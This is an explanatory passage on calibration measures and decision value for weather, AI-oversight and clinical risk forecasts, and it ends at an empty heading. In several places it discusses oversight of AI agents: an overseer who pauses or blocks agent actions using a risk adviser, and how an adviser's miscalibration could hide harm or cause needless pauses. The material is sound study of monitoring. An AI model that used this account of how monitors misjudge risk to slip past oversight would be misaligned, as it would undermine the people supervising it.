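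The heat task has the same structure, with θ as the temperature at which heat does the most harm. A low θ might suit a health agency in a temperate city where people are less used to heat.

In the wind task, the operator of an offshore wind farm promises in advance to deliver one of ten amounts of power, from a tenth of capacity to all of it. Promising more earns more, but the operator has to buy any shortfall at a penalty price. A surplus carries no penalty because the farm can reduce its output. The operator can also switch the turbines off at a very small fixed cost.

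### Similar scores, different costs

The two models looked much alike on the usual general measures. Raeth and Ludwig used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which covers the whole range of temperatures or wind speeds. They also checked whether observations fell evenly across the forecast distributions and whether each ensemble's spread matched its typical error. The learned model's temperature forecasts were somewhat too close together, and so overconfident. Its CRPS for nighttime temperatures was slightly worse than that of IFS ENS at seven and ten days, and close to it at 15.

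The decisions brought out larger differences. This table gives the results for the learned model relative to IFS ENS:

| Task | Days ahead | Cost gap | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost, low θ (hardy crops) | 15 | up to 19% smaller | up to 15% lower |
| Frost, high θ (sensitive crops) | 15 | up to 15% larger | up to 11% higher |
| Heat, high θ | 10 | up to 18% smaller | up to 9% lower |
| Wind, heavy shortfall penalty | 1 | smaller | slightly lower |

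Two farmers with different crops should therefore choose different models, even though the models' overall scores are similar. The solar flare forecasts showed the same pattern. A general score averages over the whole temperature range, so an advantage in severe cold can cancel a disadvantage in mild cold. In the heat task, the models' ranking also varied by region, and the learned model did better in the Mediterranean than in central Europe.

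For wind power, the differences in both gap and cost were small. Raeth and Ludwig suggest that this is because the operator can promise any amount across the whole range of output, and errors cost about the same wherever the promise falls. No single part of the distribution matters much more than the rest, so the decision task measures roughly what CRPS measures. This is a conjecture, but it fits the way proper scores weight thresholds. The small advantage one day ahead may have a simpler cause, which is that IFS ENS slightly overestimated wind speeds at that lead time, leading operators to promise too much.

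A similar bias could in principle explain the frost results, because a model that is always too cold would suit farmers who lose more from a missed frost than from a false alarm. Raeth and Ludwig think this is unlikely because they found no systematic bias in forecasts 10 to 15 days ahead, and the differences remained when both mistakes cost the same. However, their test for bias pools all the forecasts, so it could miss a model that is too warm on very cold nights and too cold on mild ones.

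The percentages are also the largest differences among many combinations of θ and r, so a typical user would see a smaller difference. They compare the two models with each other, but a farmer deciding whether to use either one 15 days ahead would want to know the saving relative to the base rate, which relative economic value measures.

### Invented costs

Raeth and Ludwig wrote the cost functions themselves because they could find no weather decision already expressed in this form. Their plots of cost gaps against lead time use r = 0.6, which implies a threshold of 40%. The cost-loss ratios that Richardson collected for orchard owners were 0.02 to 0.05, which would need an r of 0.95 to 0.98. Since the ranking of the models changed with r as well as θ, the results at 40% may not hold for a real orchard.

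*The Value of Frost Forecasting* (Baquet, Halter and Conklin, 1976) simulated the decisions of orchard operators and put the value of the US Weather Service's forecasts at $5.39 per acre per day, compared with $8.57 for perfect forecasts. For a decision maker who knew nothing beforehand, the figure was $191.39. The value of a forecast evidently depends heavily on what its user would have done without it, which the comparison of two models leaves out.

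### Two versions of the weather

Raeth and Ludwig judged each model against a different record of the weather. They compared IFS ENS with the European Centre's analysis, the estimate of the atmosphere's state from which its forecasts start, and the learned model with ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather on which it was trained. This is common practice and avoids penalizing either model for small differences between the datasets, but the two simulated farmers therefore experienced slightly different winters.

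The choice of reference dataset can reverse a ranking of models. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared ArchesWeatherGen and three other learned models with IFS ENS over land in 2022, using the same reference for all models in each comparison. Against ERA5, all four learned models had better temperature scores than IFS ENS. Against the Centre's analysis, ArchesWeatherGen's CRPS two days ahead was 58% worse. The effect is probably much smaller at 15 days, when forecast errors are far larger than the differences between the datasets.

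A difference in how often extremes occur would matter at any range, because more killing frosts mean higher costs even if the forecasts are equally good. Van Velthoven and colleagues counted how often temperatures in 2022 went beyond the local records for the month. There were 1,665 cold cases in ERA5 and 2,275 in the analysis. If European frosts in 2021 followed the same pattern, some of the 15% saving for hardy crops came from the farmer using the learned model facing fewer severe frosts. ERA5 had more heat cases, 5,129 against 3,514, so the same reasoning would make the learned model's 9% saving an underestimate. These counts cover land across most of the world, so they are only a rough guide to Europe.

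The same study partly supports the overall pattern. Even when judged against the analysis, ArchesWeatherGen predicted record cold better than IFS ENS at every range tested, up to ten days. It was generally worse for heat just above the old record but better for heat far beyond it. Raeth and Ludwig also found a relative strength in severe cold and severe heat. However, the records themselves came from ERA5, which may have put IFS ENS at a disadvantage.

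### When a small gap is misleading

Decision calibration compares the average expected cost with the average actual cost. Raeth and Ludwig instead took the absolute difference between expected and actual cost for each forecast and averaged those differences, because an overall average can hide bad individual forecasts. But a single night either has a killing frost or doesn't, so even an ideal forecast's expected cost will differ from the actual cost on most nights.

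Suppose the chance of a killing frost is 10%, and a frost causes a loss of 7 if the crop is unprotected. A farmer with an honest forecast leaves the crop unprotected and expects a loss of 0.7. The actual loss is 7 on one night in ten, which differs from the expected loss by 6.3, and 0 on the other nine, which differs by 0.7. The average gap is 1.26. A false forecast of 0% leads to the same decision and the same average loss, but the average gap is only 0.7, because the farmer expects no loss and is right on nine nights in ten. If the losses are averaged before they are compared with the expected loss, the gap is zero for the honest forecast and 0.7 for the false one.

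Like the absolute-difference score described earlier, this measure gives better scores to forecasts that understate a small risk, so it could have favoured the learned model, whose temperature forecasts were overconfident. Actual cost doesn't have this fault, because no forecast can have a lower average cost than an ideal one. In the frost task, actual costs followed the same pattern as the gaps, so the reversal between hardy and sensitive crops doesn't depend on the flawed measure, and the cost figures are better evidence for it.

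The wind task shows another way to get a small gap. At long range, the forecasts were so uncertain that switching the turbines off often had the lowest expected cost. That cost is fixed, so the operator predicts it perfectly and the gap is zero whatever the wind does. Higher shortfall penalties made this choice more common, which shrank the average gap.

An overseer of AI agents could be in the same position. An adviser might give every action a 60% risk of harm when the true risk is 4%. An overseer with a 5% threshold for pausing would then pause every action, expecting a loss of 1 per action and incurring exactly that. The gap between expected and actual loss would be zero, although pausing nothing would have reduced the average loss to 0.80. Comparing the stated and actual risk of the paused actions would expose the problem, but only if someone found out which of them would have done harm.

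## One forecaster serving users whose stakes it does not know

A weather service publishes one probability of rain for everybody, and a company that sells the same AI monitor to a bank and a hospital is in a similar position. Neither can fit its probabilities to one user's threshold, as a forecaster serving a single overseer can with decision calibration. The relevant measure for such a forecaster is the largest loss its errors could cause any user.

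*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) starts with a forecaster who gives a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and 60% on the other half. It rains on 20% of the "40%" days and 80% of the "60%" days. Every forecast is off by 20 percentage points, so ECE is 0.2.

A user carries an umbrella when the stated chance of rain is at least 50%, and gets a payoff of 1 if that choice matches the weather and 0 otherwise. This user leaves the umbrella at home when the forecast is 40% and takes it when the forecast is 60%. Corrected forecasts of 20% and 80% would lead to the same choices, so the miscalibration does not reduce this user's payoff.

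A user with a threshold of 30% does worse. Suppose a precaution costs 0.3 and rain without it costs 1. Both forecasts are above 30%, so this user takes the precaution every day and pays 0.3. On the "40%" days, doing nothing would have cost only 0.2 on average. The user wastes 0.1 on half of all days, an average of 0.05 per day.

### From one decision to every decision

Hu and Wu call this 0.05 the calibration fixed decision loss. It is the average payoff one user would gain by replacing each stated probability with the event's observed frequency in the cases given that probability. For a cost-loss user whose forecaster at least ranks the cases correctly, it corresponds to the gap between the forecasts' potential value and their value when taken at face value.

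Calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest such loss over all decisions whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The decisions can have any number of actions. The limit on payoffs only fixes the scale, because doubling every payoff doubles the loss.

For the 40%/60% forecaster, CDL is 0.2, and the user who loses most has three options. Suppose these are betting on rain, betting on a dry day, and taking a certain payoff of 0.61. A winning bet pays 1 and a losing bet pays nothing. On a "40%" day, a bet on dry weather seems to be worth 0.6, so the user takes the 0.61. On a "60%" day, a bet on rain also seems to be worth 0.6, so the user takes the 0.61 again. Both bets are really worth 0.8, so the user loses 0.19 every day. This loss approaches 0.2 as the certain payoff falls towards 0.6.

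With only two options, nobody can lose more than about 0.17, because a single threshold can't be in both the 20–40% range and the 60–80% range. An overseer who can allow a command, block it or have it checked has three options much like the bettor's. An adviser whose forecasts are too close to 50% in both directions would lead this overseer to order too many checks.

Hu and Wu show that an evaluator can measure CDL without searching through every possible decision. The worst two-action decision always accounts for at least half of CDL, so trying every threshold gives an estimate within a factor of two. Linear programming gives the exact figure.

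### How ECE and CDL are related

Hu and Wu give two bounds:

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

The upper bound follows from how much a user can misjudge an action. In cases with stated probability p and observed frequency f, using p instead of f changes the expected payoff of any action by at most |p − f|, because payoffs differ by at most 1 between the two outcomes. A user might overrate the chosen action by that much and underrate the best one by the same amount, so they lose at most 2|p − f|. The average of this bound over all cases is twice ECE.

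The lower bound comes from a user who has to name a number and whose payoff is 1 minus the squared difference between that number and the outcome. This user names p when f would have been best, and so loses (p − f)² on average. Averaged over all forecasts, this loss is the calibration term in Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, which is never smaller than ECE². CDL is the largest loss of any user, so it is also at least ECE².

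Gopalan and Hu show that both ends of the range are attainable, using two forecasters that each have an ECE of ε. When ε is 0.1, the first forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain when the true chance is 60%. A user who bets on dry weather at any forecast up to 50% wins 40% of the time instead of 60%, a loss of 0.2. The second forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly from 10% to 100%, and each is 10 points too high. Its CDL is only 0.011, because for any user's threshold, only forecasts less than 10 points above it cause mistakes, and most of those mistakes lose the user little.

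The two forecasters have the same ECE, but one can cause eighteen times as much harm as the other. Errors are most harmful when many cases share the same wrong probability, because a user with an unlucky decision threshold can then get all of those cases wrong.

Here are both measures for the four advisers described earlier. The last column gives the loss miscalibration causes the overseer with a 5% threshold, as a fraction of the loss from a harmful action.

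| Adviser | ECE | CDL | Cost to the overseer with a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.022 |
| D | 0.112 | 0.153 | 0 |

Like ECE, CDL can't distinguish A from B. It also ranks C well ahead of D, which is reasonable for a forecaster who might serve anyone, because D's errors can hurt some users much more than C's can.

A small CDL can matter when harm is rare, because even an overseer who never pauses anything loses little. C's CDL is 0.025, and its errors add 0.022 to this overseer's loss, which is more than half the 0.04 that an overseer would lose on the same scale by never pausing anything.

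### Swap regret

Swap regret is the most a person could have gained, looking back over past decisions, by consistently replacing each action with some other action, for example by pausing every command they had let through. According to Hu and Wu, Foster and Vohra observed in the 1990s that a forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when no user who takes the forecasts at face value has any swap regret.

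Users can't do better by remapping calibrated forecasts than by taking them at face value. If the forecaster isn't calibrated, the user who names numbers would gain by replacing p with f.

Swap regret can miss a loss when the user remembers only the actions. The user with a 30% threshold took the precaution every day, for an average daily loss of 0.3. Never taking it would have raised that loss to 0.5, so this user has no swap regret. Yet corrected forecasts would have reduced the loss by 0.05 a day by identifying the days when the precaution was worthwhile. To find this avoidable loss, the user needs a record of the forecast behind each action. An overseer should therefore log the adviser's probabilities as well as the decisions. For some users, each forecast leads to a different action, so the actions alone are enough to find the loss. The largest swap regret over all decision problems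 therefore equals CDL.

### Better than no forecast

U-calibration, which Hu and Wu attribute to Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), is a weaker standard. The U-calibration error is the most that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 would have gained by replacing the forecasts with the base rate, which is the best single forecast for all cases.

Hu and Wu show that U-calibration error can fail to detect large miscalibration. In their example, rain falls on half of all days, and the forecaster says 25% on every day that turns out dry and 75% on every day that turns out wet. Users with thresholds between 25% and 75% make no mistakes. Users with lower thresholds always take precautions and users with higher thresholds never do, just as they would if they were told only the base rate of 50%. No user would be better off with the base rate, so the U-calibration error is zero.

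Still, a user with a threshold of 20% gains nothing from this forecaster, even though its forecasts separate wet days from dry ones perfectly. If the precaution costs 0.2 and rain without it costs 1, this user takes the precaution every day, at a cost of 0.2 a day. With forecasts of 0% and 100%, the user would take it only on wet days, at an average cost of 0.1 a day. The forecaster's ECE and CDL are both 0.25.

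An adviser with a U-calibration error of zero leaves no overseer worse off than having no advice. D would fail this test, because an overseer with a threshold of 25% does better with no advice than with D's. But overseers with very low or very high thresholds are the least likely to benefit from an adviser that passes, and an overseer guarding against rare, serious harm has a very low threshold.

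### Tiny differences between forecasts

Many machine learning researchers want a calibration measure that changes only slightly when the forecasts change slightly. The last decimal places of a model's output seldom mean anything, yet changing them can make ECE jump from 0 to almost 0.5.

The smooth calibration error avoids these jumps. Like ECE, it gives each forecast value a weight between −1 and 1, chosen to make the weighted average of the gaps between forecasts and outcomes as large as possible. ECE allows any such weights, but the smooth version requires them to change gradually with the forecast, so opposite errors in nearly identical forecasts cancel out. A closely related measure, the distance to calibration, is the average amount the forecasts would have to move to become perfectly calibrated.

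Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, show how this can harm a user. Their forecaster gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half of all days, and it never rains on those days. On the other half it gives 49.99%, and it always rains. The forecasts are only 0.01 percentage points from a calibrated forecast of 50% every day, so both smooth measures are close to zero. But a user with a threshold of 50% carries an umbrella on every dry day and never on a wet one, so CDL is 1, the highest possible value.

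If the two labels were swapped, the same user would be right every day, but the smooth measures would be just as close to zero. These measures can't distinguish the best possible adviser for this user from the worst, because the smooth weights change only gradually while the user's action switches abruptly at the threshold.

Hartline and colleagues propose adding random noise to each forecast before anyone uses it. They borrow the noise from differential privacy, a set of techniques for hiding individual records in a dataset, and use it to hide small differences between forecasts. If the noise is typically about one percentage point, the 49.99% and 50.01% forecasts both become numbers scattered around 50%. About half of the days with any given number are then wet, so the umbrella user is right half the time instead of never.

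The noise must be large enough to hide the misleading differences but small enough to keep the forecasts accurate. If the distance to calibration is ε, the best compromise is noise of roughly √ε, which reduces both ECE and CDL to the order of √ε. Hartline and colleagues prove that no other method of adjusting the forecasts without seeing the outcomes can guarantee a lower order.

Because of the square root, a distance of 1% gives a guarantee only on the order of 10% after adding noise, which is no use to an overseer worried about a 4% risk. Noise also can't recover information, whereas a user with a record of the outcomes could reverse the two labels and be right every day.

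A forecaster who wants to protect decision makers should therefore aim for low CDL from the start. Over T forecasts, Hu and Wu's method achieves a CDL of order T^(−1/2), up to a logarithmic factor. Minimizing a smooth calibration measure first and then adding noise can't guarantee a CDL below the order of T^(−1/3).

### Guarantees that nobody can check

CDL gives every user a guarantee, but an evaluator can't measure it reliably from past cases. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain why, using the example of a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose probabilities can be any number between 1/3 and 2/3. In a sample of any size, practically every forecast appears only once, so the observed frequency for each is 0 or 1. In hindsight, the user who names numbers could have replaced each forecast with the actual outcome and gained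 at least 1/9 per case.

A measure that covers every face-value user's loss on any set of cases must therefore be at least 1/9 on this sample, even though the true calibration error is zero. More data doesn't help, because the forecasts still don't repeat. Bairaktari and colleagues conclude that no measure can both cover all these users and approach zero as the sample from a calibrated forecaster grows.

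One solution is to limit which remappings count as a possible improvement. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, from November 2025, shows which limits make the problem manageable. An evaluator needs only a reasonable number of cases to estimate the largest loss if remappings must preserve the order of the forecasts, or if they can cross any given threshold only a few times.

If all smooth remappings are allowed, however, no finite number of cases is enough to estimate the loss. This is surprising, since restricting the weights to smooth ones is what makes the smooth calibration error easy to estimate. The reason is that a smooth remapping can keep its outputs so close to a user's threshold that tiny variations put each past case on whichever side suits its outcome.

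The same paper supports isotonic regression, the order-preserving recalibration that Dimitriadis and colleagues applied to the solar flare forecasts. This method merges neighbouring forecasts whose observed frequencies are in the wrong order, until the frequencies never fall as the forecasts rise. With enough data, the result is almost as good for every user as the best order-preserving remapping for that user. One correction can therefore serve all users without anyone knowing their stakes. Isotonic regression can't repair Hartline and colleagues' rain forecaster, whose forecasts are in the wrong order. It would merge them into a single forecast of 50%.

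In May 2026, Bairaktari and colleagues proposed a different compromise, which keeps all remappings but has each user round the forecast to a grid before acting on it. The rounding is random but leaves the forecast unchanged on average. On a grid of sixty-fourths, for example, 5% becomes 4.7% four times in five and 6.25% otherwise. Because the rounded forecasts repeat, an evaluator can compare them with observed frequencies.

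Their measure, soft-binned CDL, uses a grid for which the rounding error roughly matches the calibration error. If the measure equals α, no user who rounds in this way has a swap regret above 4α. The table compares it with the alternatives. The last column gives the typical value that each measure wrongly assigns to a perfectly calibrated forecaster after T cases, ignoring constants.

| Measure | Users whose loss it limits | False error after T cases |
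|---|---|---|
| CDL | everyone who takes forecasts at face value | does not shrink |
| Smooth calibration error | no such guarantee | T^(−1/2) |
| Square root of the smooth calibration error | everyone who blurs the forecasts suitably | T^(−1/4) |
| Cutoff calibration error, which uses ranges of forecasts | face-value users, compared only with order-preserving remappings | T^(−1/2) |
| Binned ECE, doubled | everyone who rounds to the bins | T^(−1/3) |
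| Soft-binned CDL | everyone who rounds to the grid | T^(−1/2) log T |

Bairaktari and colleagues also prove that no measure with this kind of guarantee can improve on T^(−1/2), so theirs is close to the best possible.

The researchers tested soft-binned CDL on simulated data, with a user whose threshold was 35%. It varied least between samples in most settings. When the forecasts ranked cases in roughly the right order, soft-binned CDL, binned ECE and the cutoff error all tracked the user's loss closely. When the researchers reversed the forecasts, the cutoff error stopped tracking the user's loss, while the correlation remained moderate for soft-binned CDL and high for binned ECE. The user in this test did not round the forecasts, which put soft-binned CDL at a disadvantage. Even so, the simulations give an evaluator with one known user little reason to replace binned ECE with soft-binned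 CDL.

When harms are rare, a guarantee that covers every user must be very tight to be useful. The overseer with a 5% threshold loses 0.04 of the largest possible loss by never pausing, so a limit of 4α is informative only if α is below 0.01. If estimation errors shrink like T^(−1/2), getting α that low takes about 10,000 cases with known outcomes, and possibly many more once constants are included. An evaluator who knows the threshold needs fewer cases. With 1,000, the estimate of the 0.022 that this overseer would save by also pausing C's "4%" cases has a standard error of only about 0.005.

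### Calibration without knowledge

Hu and Wu recount Foster and Vohra's 1998 proof that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated in the long run. Each day the forecaster states a probability of rain and then learns whether it rained. The result holds even when an opponent who knows the history and the forecaster's method chooses the weather.

A forecaster with a fixed rule loses this game because the opponent can make the day dry whenever the forecast is above 50% and wet otherwise, which keeps ECE at 0.5 or more. Foster and Vohra's forecaster instead draws each forecast at random from a distribution. The opponent may know the distribution but must choose the weather without knowing the draw. The expected ECE falls towards zero at a rate of T^(−1/3) over T days, whatever the opponent does.

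One simple way to do this is for the forecaster to keep correcting its record. Suppose it has rained on more than 40% of the "40%" days and on less than 50% of the "50%" days. The forecaster then chooses at random between 40% and 50% for tomorrow. Rain would make the "40%" record worse and the "50%" record better, and a dry day would do the opposite. If the forecaster chooses between them with the right odds, the two effects roughly cancel on average whether or not it rains. It can always find such a pair of neighbouring forecasts, or one forecast whose record is already correct, because 0% can never be too high and 100% can never be too low.

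Later work improved the rate for ECE slightly, and Gopalan and Hu's survey reports that no method can beat a rate of about T^(−0.456). Hu and Wu's method for CDL works in the same setting and also needs no knowledge of the weather. A forecaster can therefore give every user, whatever their stakes, forecasts that the user could hardly improve by remapping.

So a long record of good calibration, or of low CDL, is evidence that users can act on the forecasts as stated, but not that the forecaster has expertise. Expertise shows in resolution, and in how much less users lose by acting on the forecasts than by acting on the base rate.

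Foster and Vohra's forecaster needs to learn each outcome before making the next forecast. An adviser that monitors AI agents often can't do this, because when an overseer blocks a command, people may never find out whether it would have done harm.

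## Hospital risk models and the doctors who act on them

A doctor who orders a biopsy or prescribes a statin because of a predicted risk is in much the same position as an overseer with an AI adviser. Medical researchers have used their own version of the cost-loss model to find out when miscalibrated predictions leave patients worse off than no predictions. They also face a problem that rain forecasters don't, because a doctor's decision can change the outcome. Treatment can prevent the event a model predicted, and withholding treatment can cause it.

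### Net benefit and decision curves

Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, they wanted an alternative both to statistical measures such as calibration, which don't directly measure clinical value, and to full decision analyses, which are too unwieldy for routine use. The method starts with the doctor's or patient's threshold, t. A model flags every patient whose predicted risk is at least t. Its net benefit is

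TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t),

where n is the number of patients, TP (true positives) is the number of flagged patients who have the event, and FP (false positives) is the number who don't. The factor t/(1 − t) is the odds at the threshold. At a threshold of 20% the odds are 1 to 4, so finding one cancer is worth four needless biopsies. A clinician might put this as a willingness to do up to five biopsies to find one cancer.

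This is the cost-loss model in different units. Acting on a patient who would have had the event saves L − C, and acting on anyone else wastes C. If the base rate is b, the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F, the average saving compared with never acting is

bH(L − C) − (1 − b)FC.

Dividing by L − C turns the first term into bH, which is TP/n, and the second into (1 − b)F × C/(L − C). With t = C/L, the ratio C/(L − C) equals t/(1 − t), and the result is net benefit. A net benefit of 0.02 therefore means using the model is worth as much as correctly treating 2 more patients in every hundred with no false alarms.

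Adviser B from the earlier example lowers the expense of an overseer with a 5% threshold from 0.80 to 0.36. Dividing that reduction of 0.44 by L − C, which is 19, gives B's net benefit, 0.023. Perfect foresight would have a net benefit equal to the base rate, 0.04. Dividing B's net benefit by that of perfect foresight gives B's relative economic value, 0.58. For thresholds below the base rate, we must first subtract the net benefit of always acting from both net benefits.

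A decision curve plots a model's net benefit against the threshold. Researchers compare it with two reference lines, one for treating no one and one for treating everyone. The first is always zero. The second falls as the threshold rises and reaches zero when the threshold equals the base rate. Researchers call a model clinically harmful at any threshold where its curve is below either line.

Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) explain in *Extensions to decision curve analysis* that the method's main practical advantage is that it doesn't usually need separate data on costs and preferences. A doctor only has to name a threshold. But Hoessly (2026) warns in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* that net benefit becomes arbitrary when the threshold is unrelated to the real harms and benefits of the treatment.

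Hoessly also rewrites the formula so that a bad result is easier to diagnose. If a model flags a share s of patients, and a fraction r of those have the event, its net benefit is s(r − t)/(1 − t). As with yes/no rain forecasts, the model beats treating no one exactly when r is above the threshold t, and beats treating everyone exactly when the event rate among unflagged patients is below t. In one of Hoessly's examples, a simple model that uses only age and blood pressure does worse than treating everyone at thresholds from about 10% to 23%, so the event rate among its unflagged patients must be above the threshold in that range.

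### Overstated and understated risks

Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, used simulations to study how miscalibration changes net benefit. Each simulated patient had one measurement, such as the level of a chemical in the blood, that tended to be higher in patients with the event. The researchers varied how well this measurement separated the two groups and set the base rate at 1%, 20% or 70%. They simulated 500,000 patients in each setting, so chance barely affected the results.

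The researchers had simulated the patients, so they knew everyone's true risk and could distort it. To overstate or understate all risks, they multiplied the odds by a constant. To make the risks too extreme, they pushed high risks up and low risks down, a pattern typical of models that fit their original data too closely. They also tried the reverse, with risks too close to the base rate. None of these distortions changed how the patients ranked by risk.

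Their set-up is simple enough to calculate exact values for two thresholds. The base rate in this table is 20%. The model has an AUC of 0.76, so a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it 76% of the time. The distorted versions multiply or divide the odds by 2.7, so a true risk of 20% appears as 40% or 8%.

| | Net benefit per 1,000 patients at a 10% threshold | Net benefit per 1,000 patients at a 40% threshold |
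|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 111 | −333 |
| Calibrated model | 126 | 26 |
| Risks overstated | 117 | −29 |
| Risks understated | 103 | 10 |

Both distortions lower net benefit at both thresholds, but each is harmful, meaning worse than treating everyone or treating no one, at only one. With a 40% threshold, the overstated model leads doctors to treat patients whose true risk is only 20%, and treating no one would be better. With a 10% threshold, it still leads to too much treatment, but it is better than treating everyone because the patients it leaves out all have a true risk below 4%. The understated model is harmful at the 10% threshold because it leaves out patients with true risks of up to 23%.

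Van Calster and Vickers found this pattern throughout. Overstated risks were sometimes harmful at thresholds above the base rate, and understated risks were sometimes harmful below it. Risks that were too extreme could be harmful both above and below it. Risks that were too close to the base rate reduced net benefit, but never below that of the better default. The four advisers also fit the pattern. The base rate was 4%, and D, which overstates risk, was harmful at a threshold of 25%, while C, which understates it, was harmful at 0.8%.

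An adviser that is too timid is therefore safer than one that is too confident. If the threshold for acting is above the base rate and a timid adviser states a risk above that threshold, the true risk is even higher, so acting is right. Likewise, if the threshold is below the base rate and the stated risk is below the threshold, the true risk is even lower, so not acting is right. However, an overseer with a timid adviser will miss some cases that needed action.

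The simulated models were less sensitive to miscalibration when they had better discrimination, the medical term for how well a model separates patients with the event from those without. They were also less sensitive when the threshold was close to the base rate, where the two defaults are least useful.

A hospital that uses one fixed risk threshold needs its model to be calibrated only at that threshold. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves that, if the event rate rises with a model's score, the model has the highest net benefit of all its recalibrated versions if and only if it is calibrated at that threshold.

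### Real models at real thresholds

In 2012, English doctors considered statins for patients whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was at least 20%. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes England's treatment guidelines, lowered this threshold to 10% in July 2014, according to *Impact of lowering the risk threshold for statin treatment on statin prescribing*. One way to calculate the risk was with NICE's modified Framingham score.

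*Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom* (Collins and Altman, 2012) compared this score with QRISK2, a British model. In its large group of general practice patients, 6.6% of women and 8.7% of men developed cardiovascular disease within ten years. Van Calster and Vickers report that the NICE version overstated the risk for both sexes and was harmful at thresholds of around 20% and higher. The threshold doctors were using was therefore at or near the point where giving statins to nobody would have had a higher net benefit than using the score. If the score was harmful at a 20% threshold, Hoessly's condition implies that fewer than 20% of the patients it flagged there went on to have the disease.

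The score became harmful only at thresholds of about 20% and above, so the same errors would not have made it harmful at the 10% threshold that NICE adopted two years later. The harm at higher thresholds is the first of the two failures in the simulations, in which the risks are overstated and the threshold is well above the base rate.

Van Calster and Vickers found a wider failure in a model for men who had had chemotherapy for testicular cancer. Surgeons often remove the remaining lymph nodes, but the operation has no benefit if the tissue is benign. The researchers built the model on 150 patients in Norway to predict whether the tissue was benign. When they tested it on 315 patients in Indiana, the AUC dropped from 0.85 to 0.77, and the predictions were far too extreme. At thresholds between 65% and 90%, using the model gave a lower net benefit than classifying nobody as benign.

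Those are plausible thresholds, since a surgeon would want strong evidence that the tissue is benign before leaving it in place. A hospital following the model would have done worse than one that operated on every patient. Recalibration removed the harm, but the researchers corrected and retested the model on the same patients, so the correction looks somewhat better than it would on new ones.

A comparison of two prostate cancer models shows why discrimination alone is a poor reason to choose a model. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on confidence intervals for net benefit, gives AUCs of 0.67 for the Sunnybrook model and 0.61 for the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial model. The base rate among the men tested was 41%. The Sunnybrook model understated risk at lower thresholds, and using it was harmful at some of them. A man who wanted a biopsy unless his risk was very low might have been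 better off ignoring the more discriminating model and having the biopsy.

Miscalibration often does less damage than this. *Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults* found that the original fall-prediction model beat both defaults at every clinically relevant threshold, from 10% to 25%. Recalibration raised its net benefit only slightly.

In these comparisons, net benefit treats every recorded event as one that treatment could have prevented, and every patient without an event as one who didn't need treatment. But in a group followed for ten years, some high-risk patients will have avoided a heart attack because they started statins, and these patients count as false positives. Part of the NICE score's apparent overestimate could therefore come from successful treatment, and its net benefit for deciding whom to treat may have been higher than measured.

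### Risk under current care

A model trained on ordinary hospital records estimates how often patients have an event when doctors treat them as usual. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) calls this the risk "under current care". The model's estimates can be perfectly calibrated and still be the wrong numbers to use when deciding whether to change that care.

A well-known example is a model from the 1990s that predicted deaths from pneumonia. Its developers hoped doctors could safely send low-risk patients home. The model rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had usually given them effective intensive care. Sending them home would have deprived them of the care that kept their risk low.

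Adding treatment to the model as another input doesn't solve the problem. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk that used records from over 400,000 people. For a woman who smoked and took blood pressure medication, it predicted a five-year risk of 11%. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowered the predicted risk to 8%. The medication almost certainly wasn't harming her. Doctors had prescribed it to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raised their risk but wasn't an input to the model.

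Using records from only one kind of patient has the same fault. A review of models for extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body, found 58 studies, all of which included only patients who had received ECMO. Yet 11 of the studies aimed mainly to help doctors decide who should receive it.

The cost-loss rule shows what number the doctor needs instead. The rule assumes that acting prevents the whole loss, so the only risk that matters is the risk without action. Treatments usually prevent only part of it. If the risk is q₀ without treatment and q₁ with it, treatment is worthwhile when

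q₀ − q₁ > C/L.

The doctor needs to know the patient's risk with treatment and without it, or at least the difference between the two. A high risk is a good reason to treat only if treatment would lower it.

### Predictions that come true because doctors believe them

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, contrast medicine with weather forecasting, where the forecast does not affect the outcome. In hospitals, predictions can undermine or fulfil themselves. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives an example of each. Doctors may respond to a high predicted risk of readmission with extra care that keeps the patient out of hospital. They may also withdraw treatment because the predicted risk of death is high, and the patient then dies.

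Balcarcel and colleagues describe how such a prediction could grow more extreme over time. Suppose a hospital doesn't offer ECMO to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on past records predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. Doctors withhold ECMO and the patients die. When the hospital retrains the model on these new records, its prediction drops to 0%. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but no patient in this group receives it, so the records never show the improvement.

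In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) analyse a similar case mathematically. A medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. A model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so these were the patients it helped most.

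Their main results concern AUC. In this example, survival falls in the group that already had the worse prognosis, so the two groups become easier to tell apart and the AUC rises. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, they found harmful policies that increased the AUC by more than 0.1. A helpful model can lower the AUC, because if doctors treat only high-risk patients and the treatment works, those patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's.

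### Calibrated before and after

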